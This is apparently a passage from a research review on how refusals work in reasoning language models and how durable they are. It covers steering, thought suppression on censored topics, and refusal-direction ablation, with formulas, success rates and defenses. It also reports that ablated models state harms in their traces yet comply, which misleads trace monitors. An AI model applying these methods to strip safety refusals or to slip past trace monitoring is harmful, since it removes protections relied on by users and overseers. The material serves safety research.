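In some models, the last few tokens of the trace seem to matter most. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal at every point in the trace. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the estimate rose to about the level seen in better-aligned models, held steady, and then dropped abruptly just before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

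Stopping the reasoning trace early made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. The researchers also attributed the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%. This is evidence that the poorly aligned models still had much of what they needed to refuse, and that something late in the process was suppressing it.

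However, the steady stretch before the drop may not reflect an intention to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, so a high estimate in the middle of a trace could mean only that the model represents the subject as harmful.

Yin and colleagues tested both distilled models and models they classed as RL-trained. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, in the RL group, had little or no cliff. But they associate the cliff with poor safety alignment rather than with a training method, and the two groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to separate these explanations.

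### Steering with the original trace, no trace or a new one

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of what the trace contributes. They took 100 harmful requests that R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused and steered the model away from refusal, which means they shifted its internal activity in a chosen direction while it ran. They did this under different conditions for the trace.

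| Steering | Trace | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Newly written under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The steered model wrote only a new final answer after the original trace, so the 39% measures how often steering can overcome reasoning that had led to a refusal. A second version of the steering, which took its direction from the end of the trace instead of the end of the request, reached 43%. With only 100 requests, that difference is too small to mean much.

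Yang and colleagues removed the trace to test whether the original text was helping to maintain the refusal. They conclude that it was, because compliance rose to 70%. But they don't report how often the model complied with no trace and no steering, so some of the increase may have come from removing the trace alone. That would make steering look more effective than it was.

When the model wrote a new trace under steering, which could affect both the reasoning and the answer, compliance reached 94%. Yang and colleagues then turned the steering off and gave the model the new trace to isolate the effect of the text. Compliance was 48%, so the text alone produced about half the effect.

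The two influences may also reinforce each other. Steering with the original trace reversed 39 refusals, and the new trace alone reversed 48. These groups contain at most 87 different requests, but the combination reversed 94 refusals, so at least seven requests would have needed both changes. Scoring errors could explain a margin this small, since the judge model agreed with human labels on only 86% of a 50-response sample. They are a much less plausible explanation for the differences between 39%, 70% and 94%.

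The 94% is the most relevant figure for durability, because permanently editing a model's weights changes how it writes its trace as well as its answer. In this experiment, the trace protected refusals best when the model had written it before the intervention, and someone running a modified model would not normally have such a trace. The 39% is good evidence that the trace affects refusal, but it doesn't measure how hard a reasoning model is to modify.

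A reasoning trace may adapt to a changed decision without being its main cause. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, and could predict some of them before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the changed decision in its new trace instead of resisting it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the text still had a large effect after they removed the steering, so it must have done more than justify a decision already made.

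These experiments don't establish how RL affects the link between a model's reasoning trace and its final answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B was not itself trained with RL, but learned by imitating complete responses. If most of those responses paired a trace that rejects the request with an answer that refuses, imitation alone could produce a strong link. RL could strengthen or weaken that link, depending on what the developer rewards. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't directly train the trace to agree with it, but R1's safety reward covered both the trace and the answer.

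Repeating the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B would be informative because its answers follow its traces very closely. But it is a single model with its own size, data and safety training, so the result wouldn't isolate the effect of RL. To do that, researchers would have to run all these conditions, including the missing control, on the two copies in the controlled experiment outlined earlier.

### Thought suppression on censored topics

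The experiments so far concern safety refusals, which usually come with a trace. On politically restricted subjects, the distilled versions of R1 often open the trace and close it immediately. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, call this "thought suppression". They gave three Qwen-based distillations 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 that they expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable.

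| Model | Type of request | Refused | Skipped the trace | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| | Political | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| | Political | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| | Political | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |

At least 95% of the political refusals had an empty reasoning trace, compared with fewer than 20% of the refusals of harmful requests. On harmless requests, the models left the trace empty at most 3% of the time. Topic censorship and safety refusal therefore look quite different in these models, even when the final answers apologize in similar ways.

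On another 33% to 44% of the political requests, the models skipped the trace but answered without a recognizable refusal phrase, often with an answer closer to the Chinese government's position. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of this censorship. The models were more likely to refuse outright when asked about historical events or criticism of leaders, and more likely to give the government's position when asked about sovereignty, such as Taiwan's status.

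Cyberey and Evans then looked for an internal signal of thought suppression in the 7-billion-weight model. They compared its activity when it was likely to start reasoning with its activity when it was likely to close the trace at once, and found a direction that tracked the difference. The signal was strongest on political requests, weaker on harmful ones and weakest on harmless ones. Pushing the activity along this direction made the model more or less likely to reason, depending on which way they pushed it. In the published examples, pushing it toward reasoning led the model to supply information it had previously withheld.

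The signal for thought suppression appears to be separate from the one for ordinary refusal, because the models usually write a full trace before refusing harmful requests. A refusal direction extracted from harmful requests could therefore miss thought suppression, and removing that direction might leave political censorship in place.

An empty trace doesn't seem to cause refusal by itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 responses from the 70-billion-parameter distillation of R1. Half were refusals, and 96% of those had an empty trace, but only 60% of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless requests, it refused three. More likely, something about certain requests triggers both the empty trace and the refusal.

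The full R1 behaves similarly. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1's censored responses lack reasoning and contain either a refusal or a stock positive statement about China, even when the model runs locally. The distilled versions most likely learned this by imitation, perhaps from the non-reasoning samples in their training data. R1 itself trained on the same samples before its final round of RL, so its thought suppression may also come from SFT. The ease or difficulty of removing this censorship is therefore weak evidence about the durability of behavior learned through RL.

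R1 also censors some answers after reasoning about the subject. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the model's traces and final answers on the 99 topics with the most censored articles in an existing dataset. The trace contained more keywords related to the request than the answer did in nearly all cases. Making the model write a trace is not enough to remove topic censorship, because the model can still leave sensitive material out of its answer.

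## Experiments that remove the refusal direction, and their effect on reasoning

Refusal ablation deletes the part of a model's activations that lies along the refusal direction, whereas steering shifts the activations away from refusal by a chosen amount. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, calls ablation the standard way to make popular "uncensored" models. Ablation removes most refusals from both reasoning and chat models, but the edited reasoning models tend to reason worse.

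### How ablation works

At each token, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which every layer of the network reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded this activity in 13 chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, as they processed harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

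r = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

Scaled to a length of 1, r is the direction to delete. The dot product r·x measures how much of an activity x lies along r, and ablation subtracts that part:

x′ = x − r(r·x)

Real models use thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1).

r·x = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

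x′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The remaining activity has no component along r, because 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. Any part of the activity at right angles to r is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues prove that deleting r throughout the model while it runs is equivalent to editing the weights once so that no layer can add anything along r.

The chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before ablation and far fewer afterward. Adding r increased refusals, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, ablation changed scores on general knowledge, science questions and grade-school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers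 misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

It is less clear what r represents. The two groups of requests differ in how harmful they are as well as in how the model responds, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that r could stand for "harm" or "danger". r may also partly reflect the requests' subject matter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a study that found no working refusal direction when the harmless requests covered the same topics as the harmful ones.

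### Why it can damage other abilities

Ablation would have no side effects if the model used r for nothing but refusing. Suppose that some useful feature, such as one that registers a contradiction, has its own direction. The cosine between that direction and r is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. After ablation, the feature keeps this share of its length:

√(1 − cosine²)

After ablation, a feature with a cosine of 0.5 to r keeps 87% of its length, and one with a cosine of 0.1 keeps 99.5%. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so ablation barely changes features unrelated to refusal. It should mostly damage features that overlap with r, which would fit the drop on TruthfulQA.

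Ablation also sets the activity along r to zero, which may not be a normal level. If the activity averages 5 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones, ablation makes it 0 on both, a level the later layers may never have received in training. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that ablation doesn't guarantee a meaningful result, and reports a model that produced nonsense afterward.

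Long reasoning may magnify small losses in accuracy. If an edit causes an error in 1% of steps and the model corrects none of them, a one-step answer has a 99% chance of being error-free, but a 50-step solution has only about a 61% chance (0.99^50). Reasoning models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the real effect could be smaller. Still, tests with short answers may miss damage that appears in a long trace.

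### Results on four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried ablation on the same four models whose traces they had resampled. They took a pool of harmful and borderline requests and compared the model's activity on those it consistently refused with its activity on those it consistently complied with. Their r therefore reflects the decision to refuse more directly than the r from chat models does, although the refused requests were probably more harmful on average than the others.

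They calculated two directions for each model. The prompt direction came from activity at the end of the user's request, before any reasoning. The trace direction came from activity averaged over the whole reasoning trace. They then tested the edited models on 487 held-out requests.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after removing the prompt direction | Refused after removing the trace direction |
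|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The largest fall was in GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of the four models with its own RL and documented safety training. By this measure, neither the RL nor the safety training made its refusals hard to remove.

But the table makes ablation look more complete than it was, because Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a request as refused only if its average StrongREJECT score was below 0.4. Suppose a model responds to a request 25 times, refusing 10 times, which scores 0, and scoring 0.7 on each of the other 15. The average is 0.42, so the request doesn't count as refused even though the model refused it 40% of the time.

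Their test on 24 harder requests avoids this problem. All four models had always refused these requests before the edit. The table gives the average score afterward, where 0 is refusal and 1 is full compliance.

| Model | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

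The edited model's answers usually either complied fully or didn't comply at all, so an average near 0.5 here doesn't mean that most answers were half-helpful. With the trace direction removed, the standard deviation for GPT-OSS-20B was 0.46, close to the maximum possible on this scale.

Some of the failures were unfinished outputs rather than refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished outputs a score of 0, and GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of the time with the prompt direction removed. The average over all outputs was 0.56, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94 (0.56 ÷ 0.60). Removing the prompt direction therefore almost eliminated refusal in the outputs that the model finished. With the trace direction removed, only 4.1% of outputs were unfinished, so most of the low scores were refusals.

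Yamaguchi and colleagues call ablation less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models because the best choice of direction varied from model to model, and two of the four models still resisted the hardest requests about half the time after ablation. Qwen3-8B, a distilled model, resisted about as much as GPT-OSS-20B, so the comparison gives no sign that RL caused the resistance.

The comparison with chat models is loose, because no chat model was given the same test. In Arditi and colleagues' results, some chat models were not easy to change either. On HarmBench, ablation succeeded on 75% to 84% of requests for the Qwen chat models. For Llama-2 chat models, it succeeded on only 4% to 23% with Meta's default safety instructions and on 61% to 80% without them.

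The studies also score refusals differently. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases and checked separately for unsafe content. When Yang and colleagues tried phrase matching on 50 hand-labeled responses to harmful requests, it identified only 36% of the refusals, compared with 84% for a judge model. A study that used phrase matching alone could greatly overstate how well ablation works on a reasoning model.

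### Whether the reasoning stays coherent

A coherent reasoning trace can still reach a wrong answer, and an accurate model can write a trace that doesn't match what it then does. Coherence, accuracy, and agreement between trace and answer therefore have to be measured separately.

The simplest sign of lost coherence is a trace that never ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues limited the length of each output and counted how often the models failed to finish on the 24 hard requests.

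| Model | Unfinished before | Prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.8% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.4% | 39.9% | 4.1% |

Most traces stayed coherent, but some looped endlessly or turned into gibberish, most often in GPT-OSS-20B. It is unclear why removing the prompt direction affected this model so badly and the others hardly at all.

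The low figures may not apply to every ablated model. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried several versions of each direction and chose one partly because the model still produced complete, coherent text. Someone who checks only whether the model has stopped refusing could easily publish a more damaged one. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used part of the held-out set to make their choice, which could make the published results slightly too favorable to ablation.

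### Whether it stays accurate

Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the trace direction and measured the models' accuracy on three tests of harmless tasks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and a short version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH (varied reasoning problems). Accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of its original value. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve between 42% and 57%.

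Single results on these tests can be noisy. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 points. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. If ablation made no difference and each result were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 10 of 12 would fall about 2% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the certainty, because each edited model took three tests and the 12 results therefore aren't fully independent.

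These losses are larger than those Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. Refusal may overlap more with other abilities in reasoning models, or the harder tests may expose damage that grade-school mathematics and multiple-choice questions don't. Running ablated chat models on AIME would help distinguish these explanations. Some of the loss may also come from incoherence, since a model that loops until it reaches its token limit has its answer marked wrong.

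Accuracy tests can miss other changes caused by ablation. Fafuła had two chat models, and ablated versions of them from a single publisher, predict whether stocks would rise or fall in the following week. The four models made 21,600 predictions and never refused, so ablation had no refusals to remove on this task. Given the same evidence, the ablated models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for a Gemma 4 model and 7.4 for a Qwen3 model.

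The models also expressed less doubt. When asked for one honest sentence against its own prediction, the Gemma model went from 3.7 uncertainty words per 100 words to 2.7, and the Qwen model from 3.5 to 1.3. Fafuła finalized the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data, so this result is weaker than the one on optimism, which Fafuła had predicted in advance. The confidence that the models stated as a number fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

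Less doubt could matter a good deal for a reasoning model, because such models often correct their mistakes by expressing doubt in the trace. This remains a guess, since Fafuła's models answered without traces. Such comparisons also go wrong easily. Fafuła had to discard an entire run because the ablated Gemma model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. Without a check of the exact input, the template's effect would have looked like an effect of ablation.

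### Whether the trace still matches the answer

An edited model can still write cautions in its trace and then comply. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' examples, the ablated Qwen3-8B writes several times that what the user wants is illegal, raises the option of saying so, and then gives the steps, labeled hypothetical and not recommended. In another, GPT-OSS-20B writes that it shouldn't give instructions that someone could misuse, then treats the request as fiction and answers it.

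Before the edit, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces identified the request as disallowed under OpenAI's policy and concluded that the model must refuse. After the edit, the traces in the published examples offered innocent explanations, such as that the user might be a scientist or a novelist. They still indicated that something was wrong but no longer gave this as a reason to refuse.

One explanation is that recognizing harm and refusing are separate processes. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research that found separate representations of the two. Ablation could then remove the refusal but leave the recognition, so the model would still describe the danger in its trace but no longer act on it. Anyone monitoring such a model by looking for expressions of concern in its traces could be falsely reassured.

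The reverse can also happen, where the model reasons toward complying but refuses in its answer. When Yang and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Llama-8B a compliant trace without steering, it refused about half the requests. A permanently edited model wouldn't normally have a compliant trace without steering, though.

The studies don't measure how often mismatches between the trace and the answer occur in ablated models. Yamaguchi and colleagues published a handful of examples, and StrongREJECT doesn't score the trace. Yang and colleagues looked at some steered traces and found that, unlike the Qwen3-8B example, where the caution persisted, these left out the ethical reasons that the originals had emphasized. They didn't check whether this held across all their samples. Counting mismatches properly would require a judge that labels the trace and the answer separately, before and after the edit.

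### One refusal direction or several

The claim that refusal has several directions could mean that any one of them is enough to turn refusal off, or that refusal persists until someone removes all of them. A model would be harder to edit only in the second case.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found evidence for the first. They searched for directions that removed refusal while changing responses to harmless requests as little as possible, rather than computing a direction by subtracting averages. In chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing one of these directions reduced refusals about as well as standard ablation but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average. Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 61.1 before any edit, 52.8 after standard ablation and 56.7 with the new direction removed.

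Some of the damage from ablation therefore comes from a crude estimate of r. The losses of 5% to 30% in reasoning models might also shrink with a better estimate, so they aren't a reliable measure of how closely refusal is tied to reasoning.

Wollschläger and colleagues also found "cones", sets of directions that each control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights. The researchers found that even directions at right angles influenced one another as activity passed through later layers, so they devised a stricter test of independence, which several refusal directions passed.

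Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of request that models decline, from hate speech to questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Amplifying any of the directions in three chat models made them refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body.

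Removing a direction was more selective than amplifying it. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Removing a single direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 70% to 87% of the refusals in a mixed test. For most kinds, removing the direction calculated from that kind alone reversed less than a quarter. The different kinds of refusal therefore have a lot in common, but removing a direction calculated from one kind can leave the others in place. Joad and colleagues didn't test political censorship, where thought suppression seems to have a direction of its own.

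The evidence for reasoning models is mixed. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the prompt and trace directions generally had low cosine similarity, yet removing either one sharply reduced refusals in all four models. This fits the view that removing one of several directions can be enough to reduce refusals.

*Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a blog post, reports that removing a single refusal direction didn't produce enough compliance in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, but removing several did. Its author sorted about 1,200 harmful requests into 74 topics and calculated refusal directions by topic. These directions had cosine similarities of around 0.3 with one another.

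This seems to contradict the fall from 60.0% to 7.5% that Yamaguchi and colleagues achieved in Qwen3-8B with one direction. The methods differed, which may explain it: Yamaguchi and colleagues compared refusals with compliance across a wide range of requests, while the blog post compared harmful requests with harmless ones. The difficulty of the test also matters. The Qwen3-8B that Yamaguchi and colleagues edited averaged only 0.50 on the 24 hardest requests, so one direction could look insufficient in their study too if the test contained only such requests.

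Output length also affects the result. According to the blog post, Qwen3-8B sometimes refuses early and provides harmful content thousands of tokens later, so a test that stops too soon would record a refusal.

Part of the post's evidence for several refusal directions is weak. Classifiers trained from different random starting points produced different directions, but the author, replying to a reader, attributes most of this to a small early dataset of about 120 examples, mostly on cybersecurity. The results from removing directions don't depend on those classifiers.

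Removing more directions should increase the risk to other abilities. If a useful feature has a cosine of 0.3 to each of four mutually perpendicular directions, removing one leaves 95% of its length and removing all four leaves 80%. The blog post reports little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, except in Qwen3-14B, where a less precise number format may have caused the drop. But the test used only 100 questions, too few to detect a drop of a few points reliably, and didn't examine long reasoning, so it doesn't contradict the losses on AIME and GPQA.

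### Supervised fine-tuning can also make refusals resist ablation

A developer might make refusals harder to remove by spreading them across several directions, so that ablating one isn't enough. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that ablation works so well because chat models refuse in short, repetitive phrases, which produce a concentrated internal signal. They used SFT to teach three small chat models a longer refusal that gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains why the request is unethical. The training set combined 4,289 of these refusals with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers.

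They then ablated one direction from each of the original and retrained models, choosing the one that reduced refusals most without making more than 30% of the responses incoherent. The last column shows the change in the MMLU score.

| Model | Refusals | Refused before ablation | Refused after | Coherent after | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | −0.7 |
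| | Longer | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | −1.6 |
| | Longer | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | −1.3 |
| | Longer | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | −5.2 |

The retrained models still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after ablation, compared with 14% to 21% for the originals. In two of the three retrained models, ablation also damaged general knowledge considerably more than it did in the originals.

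The internal measurements fit the explanation that the longer refusals had spread the signal out. Ablation reduced the distance between the average activity on harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 13% in the retrained version.

The length and variety of the refusals may not account for the whole effect, because the retrained models also received thousands of additional safety examples and no comparison group was trained on the same number of short refusals. The scoring may also have overcounted refusals. The judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, so if ablation removed the explicit refusal and left only the neutral overview, the judge could still have counted the response as a refusal. A separate safety classifier gave similar rates of 89% to 95%, but it could have made the same mistake.

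Long reasoning traces alone don't seem to give models the same protection as these longer refusals, although a trace that discusses a request before declining it is similar in some ways. R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes long traces, but its refusal rate fell to 0.4% after one edit. However, its developer documented no safety training for it, so it may never have learned to connect its reasoning firmly to a refusal.

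Developers can also train a model to resist ablation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that training against simulated ablation reduced the success rate of real ablation from 93% to 49%.

Resistance to ablation therefore doesn't require RL. If an RL-trained model still refuses after ablation, the cause could be the way it refuses, which SFT can also teach. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about written policies through both SFT and RL, so even strong resistance in that model wouldn't show which method caused it. In the controlled experiment outlined earlier, the SFT and RL copies would need to refuse at similar length and with similar variety, or a difference in style could be mistaken for an effect of RL.

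## Comparisons of older and newer models after refusal removal

Newer open models have generally had more RL than older ones. If RL makes refusals durable, they should be harder to remove from newer models. The developer of one removal method reports that standard ablation usually works easily on older models but often fails on the latest ones, which roughly fits this prediction.

Young tested that claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) by comparing five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. The newer model was sometimes much harder to change, sometimes easier and sometimes about the same, depending on the family and the method.

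### Five pairs and two classes of method

Four of the pairs consist of models with 22 to 32 billion weights from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. The fifth consists of two smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 4 billion weights. In the four larger pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young used two kinds of methods to remove refusals. Direction-based methods delete one or a few refusal directions from the weights, as in the ablation experiments above. The optimization-based method changes the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, without assuming that refusal has a direction.

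For each model and method, a program tried 100 candidate edits. It kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a small set of requests, considering only edits that changed the model's responses to harmless requests by less than a fixed amount. Without that limit, the program could have chosen an edit that stopped the refusals by breaking the model. Effort was equal in the number of attempts but not in time. For the larger models, a direction-based search typically took 18 minutes and an optimization-based search took 81.

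Young then tested the selected models on 972 harmful requests, 772 from public benchmarks and 200 asking for malicious code. WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), labeled the refusals. The last two columns give the newer model's residual refusal minus the older model's, in percentage points. The direction-based figures average three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Pair | Refused before any edit, older and newer | Difference after direction-based removal | Difference after optimization-based removal |
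|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 |

How well refusal removal worked on the newer Gemma model depended heavily on the method. The model still refused 90.1% of the requests after one direction-based edit, slightly more than before, but only 0.6% after the optimization-based edit. Someone who had tried only the first method would have thought its refusals were almost impossible to remove.

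The difference between older and newer models also depends on which requests are tested. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than the older one's on malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points lower on public benchmark requests. In the OLMo pair, most of the difference came from the public benchmarks.

### Starting refusal rates

A newer model may keep more refusals simply because it had more to begin with. The gap between the small Qwen models barely changed, from 16.4 points before any edit to 17.3 points after direction-based removal.

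Subtracting the starting difference in refusal rates can mislead when both models end near zero. The two Mistral models began 17.9 points apart and ended up about level, which makes the newer one look much easier to change. But three of the four methods brought both models below 8%, and a refusal rate can't fall below zero, so the model that started higher was bound to show the larger drop.

Young therefore also calculated what share of each model's original refusals remained after the edit. After direction-based removal, this share was 43.4 percentage points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, and 13.5 points higher in the newer small Qwen model. In the other three pairs, the difference was less than 7 points either way. Only the OLMo difference was clearly larger than chance would explain.

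### Variation between runs

The search makes random choices, so running it twice on the same model can produce different edits. Young repeated it only for the small Qwen pair. Residual refusal changed between runs in all ten combinations of model and method, by a median of 9.4 points and as much as 25.2. After optimization-based removal, the newer model refused 14.2 points more than the older one in the first run but did not refuse more in the second.

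From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of a single run has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points. A comparison of two models involves two runs, so the standard deviation of the difference is

9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points

A difference needs to be about twice that, or 26 points, to be distinguishable from noise. Five of the 16 differences in the larger pairs are that large, though the optimization-based result for Gemma barely reaches the threshold.

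Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that results vary equally at every refusal rate. A model that refuses 4% of requests can't drop by another 9 points, and results probably vary less near 0% and 100% than in between. When Young allowed for this, only one of the 16 differences still stood out, in the OLMo pair. Both calculations also assume that the larger models vary as much between runs as the small ones.

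### The OLMo pair

The comparison between Ai2's OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct is the best evidence for the claim that refusals are harder to remove from newer models. The two models are the same size and refused almost equally often before the edits.

| Method | OLMo 2 refused | Olmo 3.1 refused |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Direction-based, first | 33.5% | 68.3% |
| Direction-based, second | 3.6% | 65.0% |
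| Direction-based, third | 27.3% | 41.7% |
| Optimization-based | 13.3% | 10.8% |

The second direction-based method removed nearly all of the older model's refusals but less than a quarter of the newer one's. But a version of Olmo 3.1 that someone else had already published refused only 0.7% of the same requests. Its average score on five ability tests was within one point of the original's.

Part of the gap comes from the architecture. Both OLMo models rescale the output of the weights that ablation edits, which restores some of the deleted direction. After Young corrected the second method for this, residual refusal fell by 3.1 points in the older model and 7.5 in the newer one. The gap shrank from 61 points to 57, so most of it must have another cause.

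One possible explanation for why Olmo 3.1 resists direction-based methods but not the optimization-based one is that it refuses in more varied ways. Young cites an experiment on a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model in which more varied refusal openings made it harder to remove refusal by deleting a single direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues saw something similar when they used SFT to teach longer refusals. But Young didn't test this explanation, and varied refusals don't require RL.

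### Resistance to a fixed effort and to any effort

The 65.0% and the 0.7% measure different kinds of resistance. Resistance to a fixed effort is how much refusal remains after someone applies a given method with a set number of attempts and a set limit on side effects. Resistance to any effort is the lowest refusal rate that anyone could reach while keeping the model useful.

A failed edit shows only that a model resists that particular edit, while a successful one also sets an upper limit on how many refusals would remain after the most effective edit possible. One edit reduced Olmo 3.1 to about 7 refusals in 972 requests, so the most effective edit would leave no more than that, however many other edits have failed. Young therefore describes the study's residual refusal rates as an upper bound, not a floor.

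Young tested eight community releases of five of the models, and four of the releases refused less than the study's best edit of the same model. For the newer large Qwen model, a community release had a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. These four releases changed the models' answers to harmless requests more than Young's edits did, but their average ability scores were within one point of the originals'. The fixed limit on side effects may therefore have excluded edits that most users would have found acceptable.

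Resistance to any effort matters more to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because once one person removes the refusals, everyone else can download the result. Resistance to a fixed effort is more useful for studying training, because it can reveal differences between models whose refusals can all be removed eventually. But if RL made refusals harder to overwrite in general, I would expect the newer OLMo model to resist both classes of method, and it resisted only one.

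### How much RL the OLMo models had

Both OLMo models were trained with RL. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training the older one with SFT, then DPO, then RL on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable constraints. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the same order for the newer one, with RL on general chat, mathematics and code. They started from a checkpoint already trained with SFT to write reasoning traces, then trained it to answer directly. They call the result a non-reasoning model, so even this pair doesn't include a reasoning model in the sense used here.

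RL seems to have changed the newer model more. It raised the older model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 49.7%, and the newer model's from 86.6% to 93.4%. On the harder AIME 2025, the newer model's score rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. The OLMo pair is therefore compatible with the idea that more RL makes refusals harder to remove with direction-based methods.

The safety scores make that explanation less likely. Each score is an average over several safety tests, and higher is better.

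| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Both models scored highest before DPO and RL. RL then lowered the older model's score by 6 points and raised the newer one's by less than 1. Most of the safety behavior must have come from SFT, which for the newer model included about 110,000 safety prompts among 2.15 million. RL could have changed how the model produces refusals without changing how often it refuses, but these scores don't measure that.

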